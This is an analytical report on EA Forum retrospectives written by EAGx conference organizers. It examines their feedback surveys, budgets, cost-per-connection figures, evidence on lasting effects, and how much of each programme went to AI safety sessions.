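# EAGx organizer retrospectives on the EA Forum and what they reveal

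## What EAGx retrospectives are and who writes them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who look for what *EAGxNordics 2019* calls "the most effective and evidence-based ways to improve the world" and try to direct their money or careers accordingly. Members work on global health, animal welfare, pandemics, the risks of advanced AI and many other problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement, runs a conference series called EA Global. It also funds a second series, EAGx, which local teams run.

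The "x" is modeled on TEDx. CEA's staff choose the speakers, decide on applications and produce the event at EA Global. At an EAGx, local organizers do all of that, while CEA supplies money, support and the event app, according to its page for *EAGxBerlin 2025*. EA Global is for people who already act on the movement's ideas, many of them professionally, while EAGx is for people in the region who know the basic ideas and want to know what to do with them. Both run for two or three days of talks, workshops and one-on-ones, which are short meetings that attendees book with each other. EA Global is larger. Its London event in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*, while the largest EAGx, in Boston in 2022, drew 935.

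The first two EAGx conferences, in Boston and Berkeley, both took place on 30 April 2016. They were overseen by EA Outreach, a separate organization that merged into CEA later that year. *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026), written by CEA staff, reports 67 EAGx events by the tenth anniversary.

CEA tells the local teams it funds what it hopes their events will achieve. The guidance its events staff gave organizers in 2023 puts connecting people first, on the reasoning that many of the movement's goals depend on deep collaborations and that more of these will form if people meet others they might usefully work with. It then lists introducing attendees to ideas that may help them choose what to work on, giving newcomers a social network, and seeding groups in new cities or countries. Teams may add their own aims. The 2023 Cambridge organizers, for instance, also wanted to move people to act.

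In 2019 CEA described the conferences as a way to spread an accurate understanding of EA ideas and to motivate people, and it encouraged networking because attendees reported getting so much from it. Its emphasis later changed, which affects how the reports read, since organizers tend to judge themselves by the goal at the time.

### Ten years of reports

After the conference, some teams post an account of it on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. They call it a retrospective, a postmortem or a report. Fifteen such accounts have been found, eleven of them through the Forum's *EAGx* tag page.

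The organizers of the 2016 Boston conference published the first retrospective that June. Shah and Cotra used the same structure for their Berkeley retrospective in September, which they wrote on behalf of the student club that had paid for the one-day conference from its own funds. They said they would have traded everything the conference achieved for four to six more signatures on the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income to effective charities. They estimated that the club's other activities that term had about five times the impact.

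Reardon and colleagues, a team of mostly students, published the next retrospective, *EAGx Boston 2018 Postmortem* (2019), nine months after their event. In August 2019, Overödder and Ljønes, of the national groups EA Sweden and EA Norway, reported on a conference in Stockholm. They had wanted to draw inactive supporters into the movement's work, but judged that they had failed, mainly because those supporters didn't attend.

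The tag page has no organizer's report between that one and July 2022. Seven followed in under two years, covering Boston and Berkeley (2022), Latin America, Cambridge, New York and Australia (2023), and Latin America again (2024). By this time connections had become the main measure. Ikta and colleagues write in *EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective* that they aimed for more connections per participant than any earlier EA Global or EAGx had produced. The remaining reports cover Australasia 2024 and three 2025 conferences (Australasia, Mexico City and Amsterdam).

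The retrospectives vary widely in length. *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* is a one-minute post with headline figures and a link to the rest. The New York team wrote a short recap for general readers, *EAGxNYC 2023*, and a longer *EAGxNYC Retrospective* for later planners and CEA. Berkeley's organizers also wrote two pieces. Their Forum post, *EAGxBerkeley 2022 Retrospective*, introduces *EAGxBerkeley 2022*, a document of more than 25 pages in which they put their names to their disagreements.

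Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues wrote the longest retrospective, 68 pages on Australasia 2024 including appendices. They had the AI model Claude write the executive summary and edited it very lightly. The summary should be read with some care, because it calls the 2024 conference the eighth EAGx in Australia, while an Australian organizer, commenting under *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx*, counted eight only after the 2025 one. These longer documents can be very detailed. *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, for example, gives the cost of each additional attendee recruited through LinkedIn.

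### Who is missing

Only fifteen reports are known for the 67 conferences, so most of the conferences have no known account by their organizers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not cover the rest, and its staff wrote in *Our first conferences in Latin America and India* (2023) that they do not usually post about each event.

Berlin is the most conspicuous gap. Repeated searches found no retrospective of its conferences, though one may exist in German, in a private document or under an unexpected title. Berlin has hosted EAGx five times, more than any other city, and its 2025 edition was larger than Amsterdam's, which had 517 attendees. On the EA Forum tag page, Berlin appears only in a call for applications and two meetup notices. The organizers' announcement of *EAGxBerlin 2026* includes the previous year's programme and a speaker's testimonial.

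The same tag page has notices for Oxford, Prague and Rotterdam in 2022, Warsaw and the Philippines in 2023, and Austin, Utrecht and Toronto in 2024, again without organizer reports. The page is not a complete index, since it shows nothing later than 2024. Six of the fifteen retrospectives come from the United States and three each from Europe, Australia and Latin America. None comes from Asia or Africa, although teams have run EAGx conferences in India, Singapore and Nigeria.

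No report on a 2026 event has turned up either, but that may partly be a matter of timing. CEA's *Upcoming conferences* calendar listed six EAGx events between late August and the end of November 2026, and past teams have taken six weeks to nine months to publish.

Previews and attendee reviews are easy to confuse with retrospectives. Naryan wrote *How Canada's first EAGx may lead to change* in July 2024, some weeks before the Toronto conference opened. He was a local member who planned to attend and lead a workshop, and he offered a theory of how such gatherings work. Attendees also publish their own impressions, as in the unofficial review thread on the 2023 Nordics conference. They have no grant to defend and can describe the mood at the event, but they see only their own part of the weekend and have no access to the budget, applications or survey data.

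### What the surveys ask, and who answers

Nearly every claim about a conference's success is based on responses to a feedback form. CEA sends a standard form after each event, and local teams sometimes add questions.

The central question is about connections, and its wording has changed over time. At Cambridge in 2023, a connection meant somebody the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, including an old acquaintance they had not felt able to approach before. In Mexico City in 2024, Ikta and colleagues asked only about *new* people whom attendees felt "able to reach out to", which excluded old acquaintances. The 2022 Berkeley form asked for the number of new connections made at the event and, separately, how many people the attendee had already known well enough to ask a favour.

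All these versions count connections regardless of how much each one matters. Somebody who swapped numbers with ten people at the afterparty therefore reports more connections than somebody who met two future co-founders. Ikta and colleagues tried to address this by asking about quality, and attendees described 42% of their connections as meaningful. The team also wanted to know whether people were still in touch three months later, but published before finding out.

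The other standard measure is likelihood to recommend, the average score out of 10 that attendees give when asked how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. Some teams convert the answers into a net promoter score, which is the percentage giving 9 or 10 minus the percentage giving 6 or less. Overödder and Ljønes reported 45 for Stockholm, and Herbert reported 63 in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*.

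Most attendees never fill in the form:

| Conference | Answers | Share of attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley 2022 | not stated; 550–600 attended | 34% |
| Latin America 2023 | 69 of 223 | 31% |
| Australasia 2024 | 127 of 259 | 49% |
| Mexico City 2025 | 60 of 182 | 33% |
| Amsterdam 2025 | 159 of 517 | 31% |

Boston did better in 2022 by having everybody complete the survey in silence at the end of the conference. The first question got 935 answers, the same number CEA now gives for total attendance. People stopped answering as the survey went on, and some later questions got only about 50 answers.

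A low response rate can skew a survey's results if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and Boston's figures suggest they did. Women were about 27% of the respondents who gave their gender, but about 45% of attendees according to their application forms. The organizers could not explain the difference.

This matters a lot for likelihood to recommend, because the scores are so close together. In seven reports on conferences from 2022 to 2025, the average ranges from 8.5 (Berkeley 2022) to 9.08 (Latin America 2023). In Amsterdam, 159 people gave an average of 8.86. If the other 358 would have averaged 8.0, the figure for the whole conference would be about 8.3, a drop about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the seven reports. The score also seems to change little when something goes wrong. Attendees in Mexico City in 2024 gave the food 4.7 out of 10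 and the conference 9.0.

Unusually, Overödder and Ljønes asked a random sample of 50 attendees a question before the conference and again three weeks afterwards. From this and the standard survey, they concluded that an EAGx does not seem to change attendees' views and plans very much, even when people enjoy it. However, interest in applying for a job at an EA organization rose by ten percentage points. The sample is too small for either result to be firm, but a before-and-after comparison can show disappointing results that a satisfaction score would miss.

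### Authors with a stake

The event's organizers write these reports, and often nobody else could, because the organizers have the invoices and the list of applicants and know which volunteers failed to turn up. They are most believable when they admit something that reflects badly on them, as Reardon and colleagues did when they reported that they had badly under-ordered lunch.

The retrospectives' overall verdicts call for more caution, because a team that hopes to run another conference has reason to show a good number of connections for the money. CEA pays for the conferences and compares its programmes by what they achieve per dollar. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, the head of its community events programme concluded, with about 75% confidence, that EAGx conferences gave better value than retreats.

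Herbert discloses that he had no confirmed funding for an event in 2026 or 2027 and wanted to hold one. He also wrote that the Dutch conferences had "improved on every metric" since 2022. His figures are more mixed, since new connections per attendee were unchanged from 2024 at 10 and women fell from 40% to 35% of survey respondents. When a reader asked in the comments how he knew that professional marketing had caused the jump in applications, he replied that he could not cleanly attribute it, and guessed that marketing explained between a fifth and a half of the increase.

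The two most sceptical verdicts came from teams with less to lose. Shah and Cotra's club had given up on getting a grant, and Overödder and Ljønes had already decided not to apply for 2020. Even they did not write with complete freedom. EA Outreach staff reviewed the Berkeley section criticizing them before publication, although the published text still describes repeated missed deadlines. When commenters read the Stockholm report as an argument against holding such conferences, someone on the organizers' side insisted that the results were more nuanced.

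Organizers keep some material private out of courtesy or convenience. Reardon's team wrote a section on how the audience received each talk but withheld it because most speakers were invited guests. Herbert provides his full survey data only on request.

An organizer can also later go to work for the funder. The New York authors described themselves in 2023 as independent contractors who did not speak for CEA. Arthur Malone, who posted their report, now coordinates EAGx conferences in the Americas as part of the EAGx team. That does not discredit what he wrote, and experienced organizers are the obvious people to hire. People with a stake in the series also sometimes publish unflattering results. The Forum user who posted the Australia 2023 report published a follow-up four months later that compared EAGx attendees with a control group and found no change in behaviour or attitudes after six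 months.

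## Attendance, budgets and what the money bought

EAGx organizers count money and connections in different ways, so readers cannot directly compare their published costs. The table gives figures for nine conferences in the currency their organizers used. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Conference | Applications | Attendance | Cost per attendee | Includes organizer pay? | Includes travel support? | Connections per attendee | Likelihood to recommend |
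|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley 2022 | – | 550–600 | – | – | – | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Latin America 2023 | about 300 of high quality | 223 | US$1,089 | no | yes | 9.68 | 9.08 |
| Cambridge 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 8.7 |
| Australia 2023 | 361 | 279 | A$577 | not stated | no | 7.31 | 8.63 |
| Latin America 2024 | – | 253 | US$501 | no | yes | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| Australasia 2024 | 371 | 259 | A$655 | apparently | no | – | 8.72 |
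| Mexico City 2025 | – | 182 | US$664 | yes | yes | 9.42 | 8.97 |
| Australasia 2025 | – | 242 | A$683 | apparently | no | – | – |
| Amsterdam 2025 | 906 | 517 | €387 | contractors, yes | not stated | 10 | 8.86 |

*EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* lists costs of A$683, A$655 and A$577 per attendee, apparently for 2025, 2024 and 2023, since it lists its food scores in that order. The A$577 figure also fits what Fodor and Sarre reported for 2023, because multiplying it by 279 attendees gives about A$161,000, close to their direct outlay of about A$160,000. The cost per attendee therefore rose while attendance fell from 279 to 242. *EAGxAustralasia 2024 Public Report* (Loughhead and Hutton, 2025) originally gave A$749.50 for 2024, but the later figure accounts for sales tax that the team claimed back.

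Amsterdam cost much less per head than the previous Dutch conference, in Utrecht, which cost €586 per head. Herbert credits the larger audience, which spread fixed costs such as the venue and sound equipment across more people. That explains most of the drop, but total spending also fell, from about €223,000 to about €200,000. If spending had stayed the same, the extra attendees would have brought the cost down to about €431 per head.

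### Attendance across the series

According to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx*, more than 24,500 people have attended EAGx conferences and the 18 EA Summits, a format CEA introduced in 2024. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline.

For EAGx the growth was probably smaller. The table in CEA's post lists 2,866 attendees at EAGx "or EAGx-like" events in 2024 and 3,238 in 2025, and gives the growth as 20%. But that increase is only 13%, so either the percentage or one of the counts is wrong. Herbert repeated the 20% figure in a comment comparing Amsterdam with the rest of the series.

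He also pointed out that some of the growth came from new conferences, including those in Nigeria and São Paulo. The Nigerian organizers reported 290 attendees in Abuja, equal to more than three-quarters of the whole increase. (Theirs is a sixteenth known retrospective, and the only one from Africa.) Growth at the existing conferences may therefore have been close to zero, as Herbert suspected.

The series also seems smaller than it was in 2022. CEA counted 3,568 attendees at five EAGx events in the second half of that year, more than in all of 2025, although one of the five was apparently a virtual conference.

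### Where the money goes

Travel support was the largest expense in Latin America. It made up $115,884 of the $242,793 spent in 2023 (48%) and $82,173 of the $126,849 spent in 2024 (65%). The share rose because the team cut venue and catering much more sharply, from about $98,500 to about $36,000.

The 2023 conference was expensive partly because the team had planned for a larger one. *What Has EAGxLatAm 2023 Taught Us* (Ikta, Aristizábal and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team had booked a venue for 350 people and food for 300. They had also expected to pay for many people to come from outside the region. Then the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of one of the movement's largest donors, and the team had to limit spending.

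In 2025 the Mexico City team received less money for travel. *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) lists $40,450 for travel support, $36,135 for organizer pay and $37,250 for food and the venue, out of a stated total of $120,849. The items add up to $121,213, a difference too small to matter here. Excluding organizer pay, which the earlier totals left out, travel was again 48% of spending.

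Amsterdam's budget looks very different. About 70% went to venue and catering and about 23% to contractors, which leaves at most 7% for travel support and everything else.

Ticket sales rarely cover much of the cost. In Latin America in 2024, 71% of attendees came free and the other 74 paid a total of $3,876, about 3% of spending. Stockholm's ticket sales covered a far larger share in 2019. Overödder and Ljønes report $13,300 from 165 tickets and expenses of about $35,750, or roughly $160 per person.

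### What a connection costs

Organizers estimate total connections by multiplying the survey average by attendance, then divide spending by that total to get the cost per connection. Ikta and colleagues argued in 2023 that every EA event should publish this figure. They reasoned that most of a conference's value comes from networking, and that the money has to do more good at a conference than it would elsewhere. They hoped that even a crude measure would give organizers a baseline and make them focus less on how likely attendees are to recommend the event.

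The team's published cost per connection was $225 for 2023, $83 for 2024 and $70.50 for 2025, but this series can mislead because the team changed its method in 2025. In the first two years, it halved the number of reported connections, because two people who meet may both report the same connection, and left organizer pay out of the cost. In 2025, it counted every reported connection and included pay.

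The figures become comparable if all three years count every reported connection and leave out pay:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported connections | 223 × 9.68 = 2,159 | 253 × 12.1 = 3,061 | 182 × 9.42 = 1,714 |
| Spending without organizer pay | $242,793 | $126,849 | $120,849 − $36,135 = $84,714 |
| Cost per connection | $112 | $41 | $49 |

A connection cost about 19% more in 2025 than in 2024. The cost also rose with pay included. Ikta and colleagues give a revised 2024 cost of $676 per attendee, which seems to include pay. That is about $56 per connection, compared with $70.50 in 2025. They disclosed both changes in footnotes and never claimed that the cost per connection had fallen.

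Cost per connection rose in 2025 because the conference cost almost as much as in 2024 (about $44,300 against $44,700, excluding travel support and pay) but had 71 fewer attendees, who reported fewer connections each. The increase is not certain, since the 2025 average of 9.42 connections comes from about 60 survey answers. If the true average was 11.2, the cost per connection was the same in both years.

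The order reverses for connections that attendees rated as impactful. These rose from 4.75 per person in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025, and the cost of each, again excluding pay, fell from about $106 to $89. The organizers wanted depth rather than scale in 2025, and on this measure they may have achieved it.

The team also defends the smaller conference because it believes several small events will create more connections across Latin America than one large one. About 50 applicants cancelled because of the limits on travel funding, but CEA used the money it saved to help start a conference in Brazil. The Mexico City figures aren't enough to test the team's belief, because they don't include the Brazilian conference's results.

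EAGx events usually count a connection once for each attendee who reports it. This makes sense if a connection means someone the attendee feels able to ask for a favour, because that feeling may not be mutual. Halving the total gives a rough number of pairs. Either method is fine as long as everyone uses the same one.

Counting organizer pay also raises the cost substantially. EAGxCambridge produced roughly 4,200 connections, which its team says cost £53 each with the core organizers' pay and £43.46 without. Including pay raised the cost by 22% there and by 43% in Mexico City in 2025. The Cambridge team says even the higher figure leaves out a lot of free labour, especially from volunteers. It attributes its low cost partly to the conference's size and partly to limits on travel grants.

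Fodor and Sarre's comparison for Australia 2023 has a similar problem. They put their cost at US$63 per connection, including travel grants and after deducting ticket sales, and compare it with an average of $152 for EAGx conferences in 2022. The $152 appears to come from CEA, which had included staff time and reduced the number of connections to allow for events that might have happened without its money. Without that reduction the figure would be about $125, so the Australian conference still looks cheaper, but by a smaller margin.

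### Whether the effects last

There is some evidence that attendees' counts of new connections are stable over time. When CEA surveyed people three to eight months after events in late 2022, they reported about as many new connections as they had at the time. This shows that people still felt able to contact each other, but not whether they had done so or whether anything useful had come of it. A member of CEA's events team has said that people answering follow-up surveys often don't remember their conversations.

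Overödder and Ljønes admitted that the Stockholm conference mostly failed to get inactive supporters to do more. A commenter defended it, pointing out that 70% of respondents said it had influenced their plans and 92% said it kept them motivated to do good. On this view, the lesson was that inactive members won't come without intensive, targeted outreach.

That is a reasonable defence of EAGx conferences in general, since a conference can't activate people who stay at home. But the 70% is hard to reconcile with the organizers' before-and-after comparison. People may well say an event influenced them even when their answers before and after it are much the same.

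Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, both members of the 2023 Australian organizing committee, tried to avoid this problem. They surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again about six months later. They put the same questions to a comparison group of non-attendees, recruited mainly through the conference mailing list and EA Facebook groups. They then compared how much each group had changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove the effect of anything that happened to both groups in the meantime.

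At the start, 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees took part. About 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. The questions covered recent EA events and donations, how many people in the community respondents knew well enough to ask a favour, and how much priority they gave to eight causes. Respondents also said when they had last done things such as reading the EA Forum, volunteering or applying for an EA job. The survey had no questions about what the conference had done for them.

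Donations were the only one of the 20 numerical measures that changed differently in the two groups, falling by A$1,263 among non-attendees and rising by A$43 among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that the conference caused this, because some Australians donate once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and their gifts appeared in the first survey but not the second. They found no significant change on any other measure, and say they can rule out effects larger than about 20% for most of them.

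The question about favours is the most relevant here because it resembles the one organizers use to count connections. Attendees in the study already knew an average of 12.9 such people before the conference. Respondents to the feedback survey reported an average of 7.31 new connections. If those had all lasted and nobody had lost touch with older contacts, the average should have risen to about 20. The study found no significant increase. The two surveys had partly different respondents, and such estimates are rough, but the result is still a reason to doubt that connections simply accumulate.

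The study's main weakness is its small sample. According to a power calculation shared by one commenter, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 points might well matter, since it could mean that a fifth of people had moved up one step, for example from last volunteering within the past month to within the past week.

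Other commenters objected to comparing attendees with non-attendees, because the groups differed from the start. Non-attendees knew only 4.9 people well enough to ask a favour, but had donated nearly three times as much as attendees. One of the study's authors replied that the groups didn't need to start at the same level, as long as they would have changed in the same way without a conference. Another commenter argued that this may not hold, because people who attend are often near the peak of their involvement and some would normally drift away. If so, a conference that kept them involved would appear to have had no effect. The author agreed this was possible, but thought any benefit should be strongest in the first six months and so should have been at least partly visible.

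CEA's events team welcomed the study and said it might work more on other kinds of outcome, but did not expect to change its view of how conferences do good. It looks mainly for concrete changes such as new jobs and collaborations, and thinks much of the value comes from a few people, very few of whom would be included in a study that followed up 38 attendees. The team acknowledged that it wants conferences to lead to more donations and connections, and found it interesting that the study showed no lasting effect on either.

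Some evidence suggests that a few cases matter most. A commenter on the Stockholm report recalled that few people made big changes after the 2018 Dutch conference, but that it helped lead to the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization. When CEA scored attendees' stories, the top three from each event accounted for 20–55% of that event's total. The scoring made such concentration more likely, though, since it gave 50 points for starting a project and one for meeting somebody inspiring.

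Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a better test, in which a larger conference would take about 60 borderline applicants, admit half of them at random and follow up both halves. This would address most of the problems above, but a commenter noted that borderline applicants may not respond to a conference the way the keenest attendees do. Randomly rejecting strong applicants would solve that, but some of those rejected would have been speakers or volunteers.

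### Conferences compared with retreats

In 2023 the head of CEA's community events programme compared five EAGx events with seven retreats, which are small gatherings also meant to build the community. He used survey answers from about 500 attendees and estimated that about 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have arisen without CEA's support. The last three rows below take those estimates into account.

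| | EAGx | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 |
| New connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Cost per connection | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per impactful connection | $378 | $797 |
| Cost per point for attendees' stories | $1,219 | $1,711 |

His best guess was that the conferences were 1.8 times as cost-effective, but he thought anything from 0.7 to 3 times was plausible, which is why his confidence was 75%. Attendees seemed to get about as much from either kind of event, so the result depends almost entirely on the conferences costing about half as much per person.

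The EAGx figures seem to include the virtual conference, which cost only $50–80 per person, or roughly $14–22 per connection. Leaving it out would reduce EAGx's cost advantage.

The retreats were also unusually expensive. A commenter from the Dutch EA organization reported that the most expensive of its first three retreats cost €260 per person, excluding staff time. Attendees at its four retreats made an average of 4.6 connections, which works out to about €57 per connection. The EAGx events cost about $124 per connection before any adjustment for what would have happened anyway. CEA's programme head agreed that the retreats he had studied were on the expensive side, because they were longer and some included travel grants, but said that EAGx costs should fall too. His comparison is a good argument against those seven retreats, but a cheap weekend retreat close to home might still create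 connections for less than an EAGx.

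## AI safety sessions and the balance of the programme

Organizers treat one-on-ones as the core of an EAGx, yet they spend much of their time planning talks and workshops. The Berkeley team called this "a strange reality" in *EAGxBerkeley 2022*. Newcomers learn from the talks and workshops which problems the movement takes seriously, so people notice when one cause gets far more sessions than another. Cambridge 2023 and Amsterdam 2025 are the only two conferences with enough published detail to count sessions by cause. At both, AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, had more sessions than any other cause.

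### From a list of causes to a timetable

Berkeley's organizers say they began their programme by making a long list of possible speakers, starting with people who lived nearby, and deciding which themes they definitely wanted. They sent the list to CEA staff for review and suggestions. Then they wrote to a few people in each cause and kept going until they had 40–50 speakers. Finally, they filled in a spreadsheet of every room and hour, trying not to schedule speakers on the same cause at the same time.

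AI safety's share of the programme can rise or fall at any of these steps. The organizers may know more AI researchers than development economists, or invite more of them. AI researchers may also be more or less likely to accept, and those who accept may get more or fewer slots. The Cambridge team published enough numbers to distinguish most of these effects.

### How Cambridge got its AI sessions

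Before the conference, the EAGxCambridge team ranked the causes it wanted to cover. AI risk, global health and poverty, and biosecurity shared the highest priority, followed by animals and global priorities research, which compares causes with each other. The team also hoped to fit in nuclear war, climate change, great power conflict, and better reasoning and decision-making in institutions.

The finished programme had 42 talks and workshops, not counting meetups:

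| Cause | People invited | Share interested | Number interested | Talks and workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 23 | 39% | 9 | 9 |
| Meta-EA | 26 | 65% | 17 | 15 |
| Global health | 14 | 43% | 6 | 4 |
| Animals | 13 | 46% | 6 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 15 | 33% | 5 | 4 |
| Other existential risks | 8 | 75% | 6 | 6 |
| Other | 4 | 25% | 1 | – |

The numbers of people interested were calculated from the team's percentages. The invitation figures for other existential risks were calculated by subtracting biosecurity from a combined figure for all catastrophic risks except AI.

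AI safety made up 21% of the sessions. Its share rises to a third when meta-EA sessions, which cover the movement itself, including community building and careers, are excluded. Of the 27 sessions outside meta-EA, 19 covered AI, biosecurity or other existential risks, four covered global health and four covered animals.

The content lead, who also led the whole team, wrote that organizers have limited control over balance because it depends on who responds, and that people who work on building the movement are especially likely to respond. This is consistent with meta-EA becoming the largest category even though it wasn't on the list of priorities. It doesn't explain the gap between AI and global health, because AI invitees were slightly less likely to be interested than global health invitees. The team invited 23 people from AI, of whom nine were interested, and only 14 from global health,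 of whom six were interested. At the same response rate, inviting 23 people from global health would have produced about ten interested speakers.

The gap then widened. Nine AI speakers were interested and the programme had nine AI sessions, while six global health speakers were interested and it had four global health sessions. Comparing speakers with sessions is rough, because interested people can drop out and some sessions have several speakers.

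The lead explained the invitations from memory in the comments. One person working on content had a background in AI safety, and halfway through the lead asked him to concentrate on AI. He could give that cause his full attention, while the lead was dividing time between all the causes and the rest of the conference. Shortly before the event the programme seemed short of content, so the team sent a large batch of invitations to people on its lists, which by then included many AI names. The lead called this a choice, made under severe time pressure, to "compromise on cause diversity for the sake of having abundant content".

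The lead gave this explanation in reply to a commenter from global health, who had found the small amount of content on that cause "a bit heartbreaking". The commenter guessed that more than one attendee in sixteen leaned towards global health, and supposed that the movement was turning away from the cause. By the team's count, global health had about a tenth of the sessions. The lead wrote that the team had "failed to meet our ambitions as regards cause diversity", and the commenter was encouraged to hear that nobody had intended the imbalance.

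The commenter and the lead wanted more balance for different reasons. The commenter thought the programme should reflect what attendees care about. The lead wanted to present effective altruism as a research question rather than a body of knowledge for newcomers to absorb, and thought this mattered more at an EAGx than at EA Global because the audience is less experienced. In Cambridge, both arguments favoured more global health content. But if most applicants had come for AI, the commenter's argument would favour more AI sessions, while the lead's would still favour more sessions on other topics.

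The recordings don't represent the Cambridge programme well. Of the 19 on CEA's YouTube channel, three have AI in the title and about as many are on global health, depending on whether one counts a talk about infecting volunteers to develop vaccines. The complaint might be hard to understand from the videos alone.

### When applicants come for AI

Berkeley's organizers chose a strong AI safety focus because the San Francisco Bay Area has many AI safety organizations, which supplied both speakers and applicants. The team gave rationality workshops a prominent place for the same reason. Between 10 and 20 of the speakers were locals who held office hours or sat on panels, and the organizers thought they had more speakers than usual mainly because so many lived nearby. In an area like this, a team that books the speakers who are easiest to get will end up with many AI sessions.

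When the survey asked attendees for their most valuable experience, several mentioned talking to AI safety and governance researchers and getting career or research advice from them. Others thought the conference was too focused on AI safety. The organizers don't say how many people gave either response.

Some complaints were about other attendees, and a different timetable would not have fixed those. People wanted an easier way to tell who was interested in AI safety and who had come mainly for another cause. One respondent had met people who thought human-level AI was so close that diversity and inclusion work didn't matter. Counting sessions by cause therefore only partly measures how much AI there is at a conference, because an attendee who skips every AI talk may still spend the weekend discussing AI in one-on-ones.

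In 2023, the New York organizers were unprepared for the demand for AI sessions. They had considered limiting the conference to longtermist causes, which concern the long-run future, when one possible venue would have had them competing with an animal advocacy summit. With only a few months left, they decided against trying anything new and planned a broad programme. Attendees' interest in AI safety and governance then "far outpaced" their interest in other causes, according to *EAGxNYC Retrospective*, and the team had to search at short notice for experienced AI professionals to speak. The finished programme had 89 sessions and 70 speakers, but the team doesn't give a breakdown by cause or a figure for the level of interest.

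The New York team suspected that it had partly caused the imbalance by not announcing speakers in advance. If people interested in other causes had seen some of the non-AI talks earlier, more of them might have applied. This is only a guess, but people do apply partly because of what they expect to find, so matching a programme to its applicants can reinforce an imbalance. A conference known for AI will attract people who want AI sessions, and a team that follows their preferences will strengthen that reputation.

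Amsterdam did publish its full line-up before applications closed. In *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th*, Herbert (2025) wrote that more than 700 people had already applied. The final total was 906, so at most about 200 people applied after seeing the full line-up. His public write-up of the event doesn't break applicants down by cause, so the New York team's idea remains untested.

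### AI's share at other conferences

Six of the 31 different talks and workshops in the Amsterdam line-up are about AI. They cover forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive, international "red lines" for AI, the state of AI governance, using AI to forecast catastrophes, how to run an AI safety initiative, and policy careers in the EU. Animal welfare has four sessions, global health three and climate two.

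That gives AI 19% of the programme, close to Cambridge's 21%. Without the sessions on giving and movement building, the skills workshops and the two sessions for first-timers, AI has six of the remaining 18 sessions, or a third, as in Cambridge. The match is partly luck, because Cambridge might have counted the sessions on AI safety initiatives and EU careers as meta-EA, which would reduce AI's share of the whole Amsterdam programme to 13%.

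Counting sessions also gives each one the same weight. Herbert's announcement opens with five headline sessions, three on global health, one on insect sentience and one on AI. In his later write-up, he singled out five speakers with standing outside the movement. They came from a global health charity, a Nobel laureate's economics lab, a campaign against nuclear weapons, a Dutch advisory council on international affairs and a diplomatic training institute. AI was the largest cause in Amsterdam, but he didn't build the publicity around it.

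In Mexico City in 2025, Ikta and colleagues tried to include topics beyond the movement's core causes. They wanted to give attendees practical tools for making better decisions at work and in their lives. They mention talks on career planning, rationality, community building and mental health, and they held 67% of the talks in Spanish. Some attendees found the sessions too introductory. The team doesn't say how many sessions were about AI, so we can't conclude from its emphasis on other subjects that AI was absent.

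The Australasian organizers asked attendees in 2025 whether any sessions had been particularly good. None of the six that people mentioned most has AI in its title. According to *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, they were:

- a talk on how effort, more than intellect, increases a person's impact
- a workshop on mental health in the movement
- a talk on running a business that donates its profits to effective charities
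- a talk on whether aid to the Pacific helps
- a workshop on changing careers in mid-life
- a workshop on policy advocacy

This is limited evidence against the idea that AI is always what an EAGx audience enjoys most. Respondents were naming sessions they had liked, and attendees who came for AI may have split their praise between several talks or spent their time in one-on-ones. Almost every talk and workshop got at least one mention.

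The same team does not think every cause needs a talk, a workshop and every other type of session at each level of experience, and it would rather run fewer, better sessions. It estimates that fewer than half of attendees are in a session at any one time. It still wants people with different interests to have a good conference, which is a looser standard than equal numbers of sessions and probably more realistic for a small event.

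Headcounts would be better evidence of what attendees choose. According to *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, the full report on that conference has attendance data for individual sessions, checked against registrations in the event app. The check is important because registrations can differ greatly from attendance. In New York, the organizers' impression was that sometimes 20–60% of the people who had reserved a seat didn't turn up. The Australian summary doesn't break the headcounts down by cause area. Neither does the 2024 summary, in which Loughhead and colleagues count 42 sessions and 37 speakers "across diverse EA topics". There is no known retrospective of a 2026 conference, so Amsterdam's December 2025 programme is the latest evidence of AI's share.

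### Whether anyone went to work on AI safety

CEA looks for new jobs and collaborations, which for the AI sessions would mean people taking up AI safety work who would not have done so without the conference. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

In Cambridge's survey after the conference, 82% of respondents planned to take at least one action from a list because of the event. About 30% resolved to work full-time for an EA organization or in one of the main causes, and 14.5% resolved to found an organization. These were intentions, and the team advised readers to treat them cautiously. The survey also grouped the causes together, so a future AI researcher and a future employee of a malaria charity would have ticked the same box. The team had heard of internships and research collaborations that came out of the event, but doesn't say in which fields.

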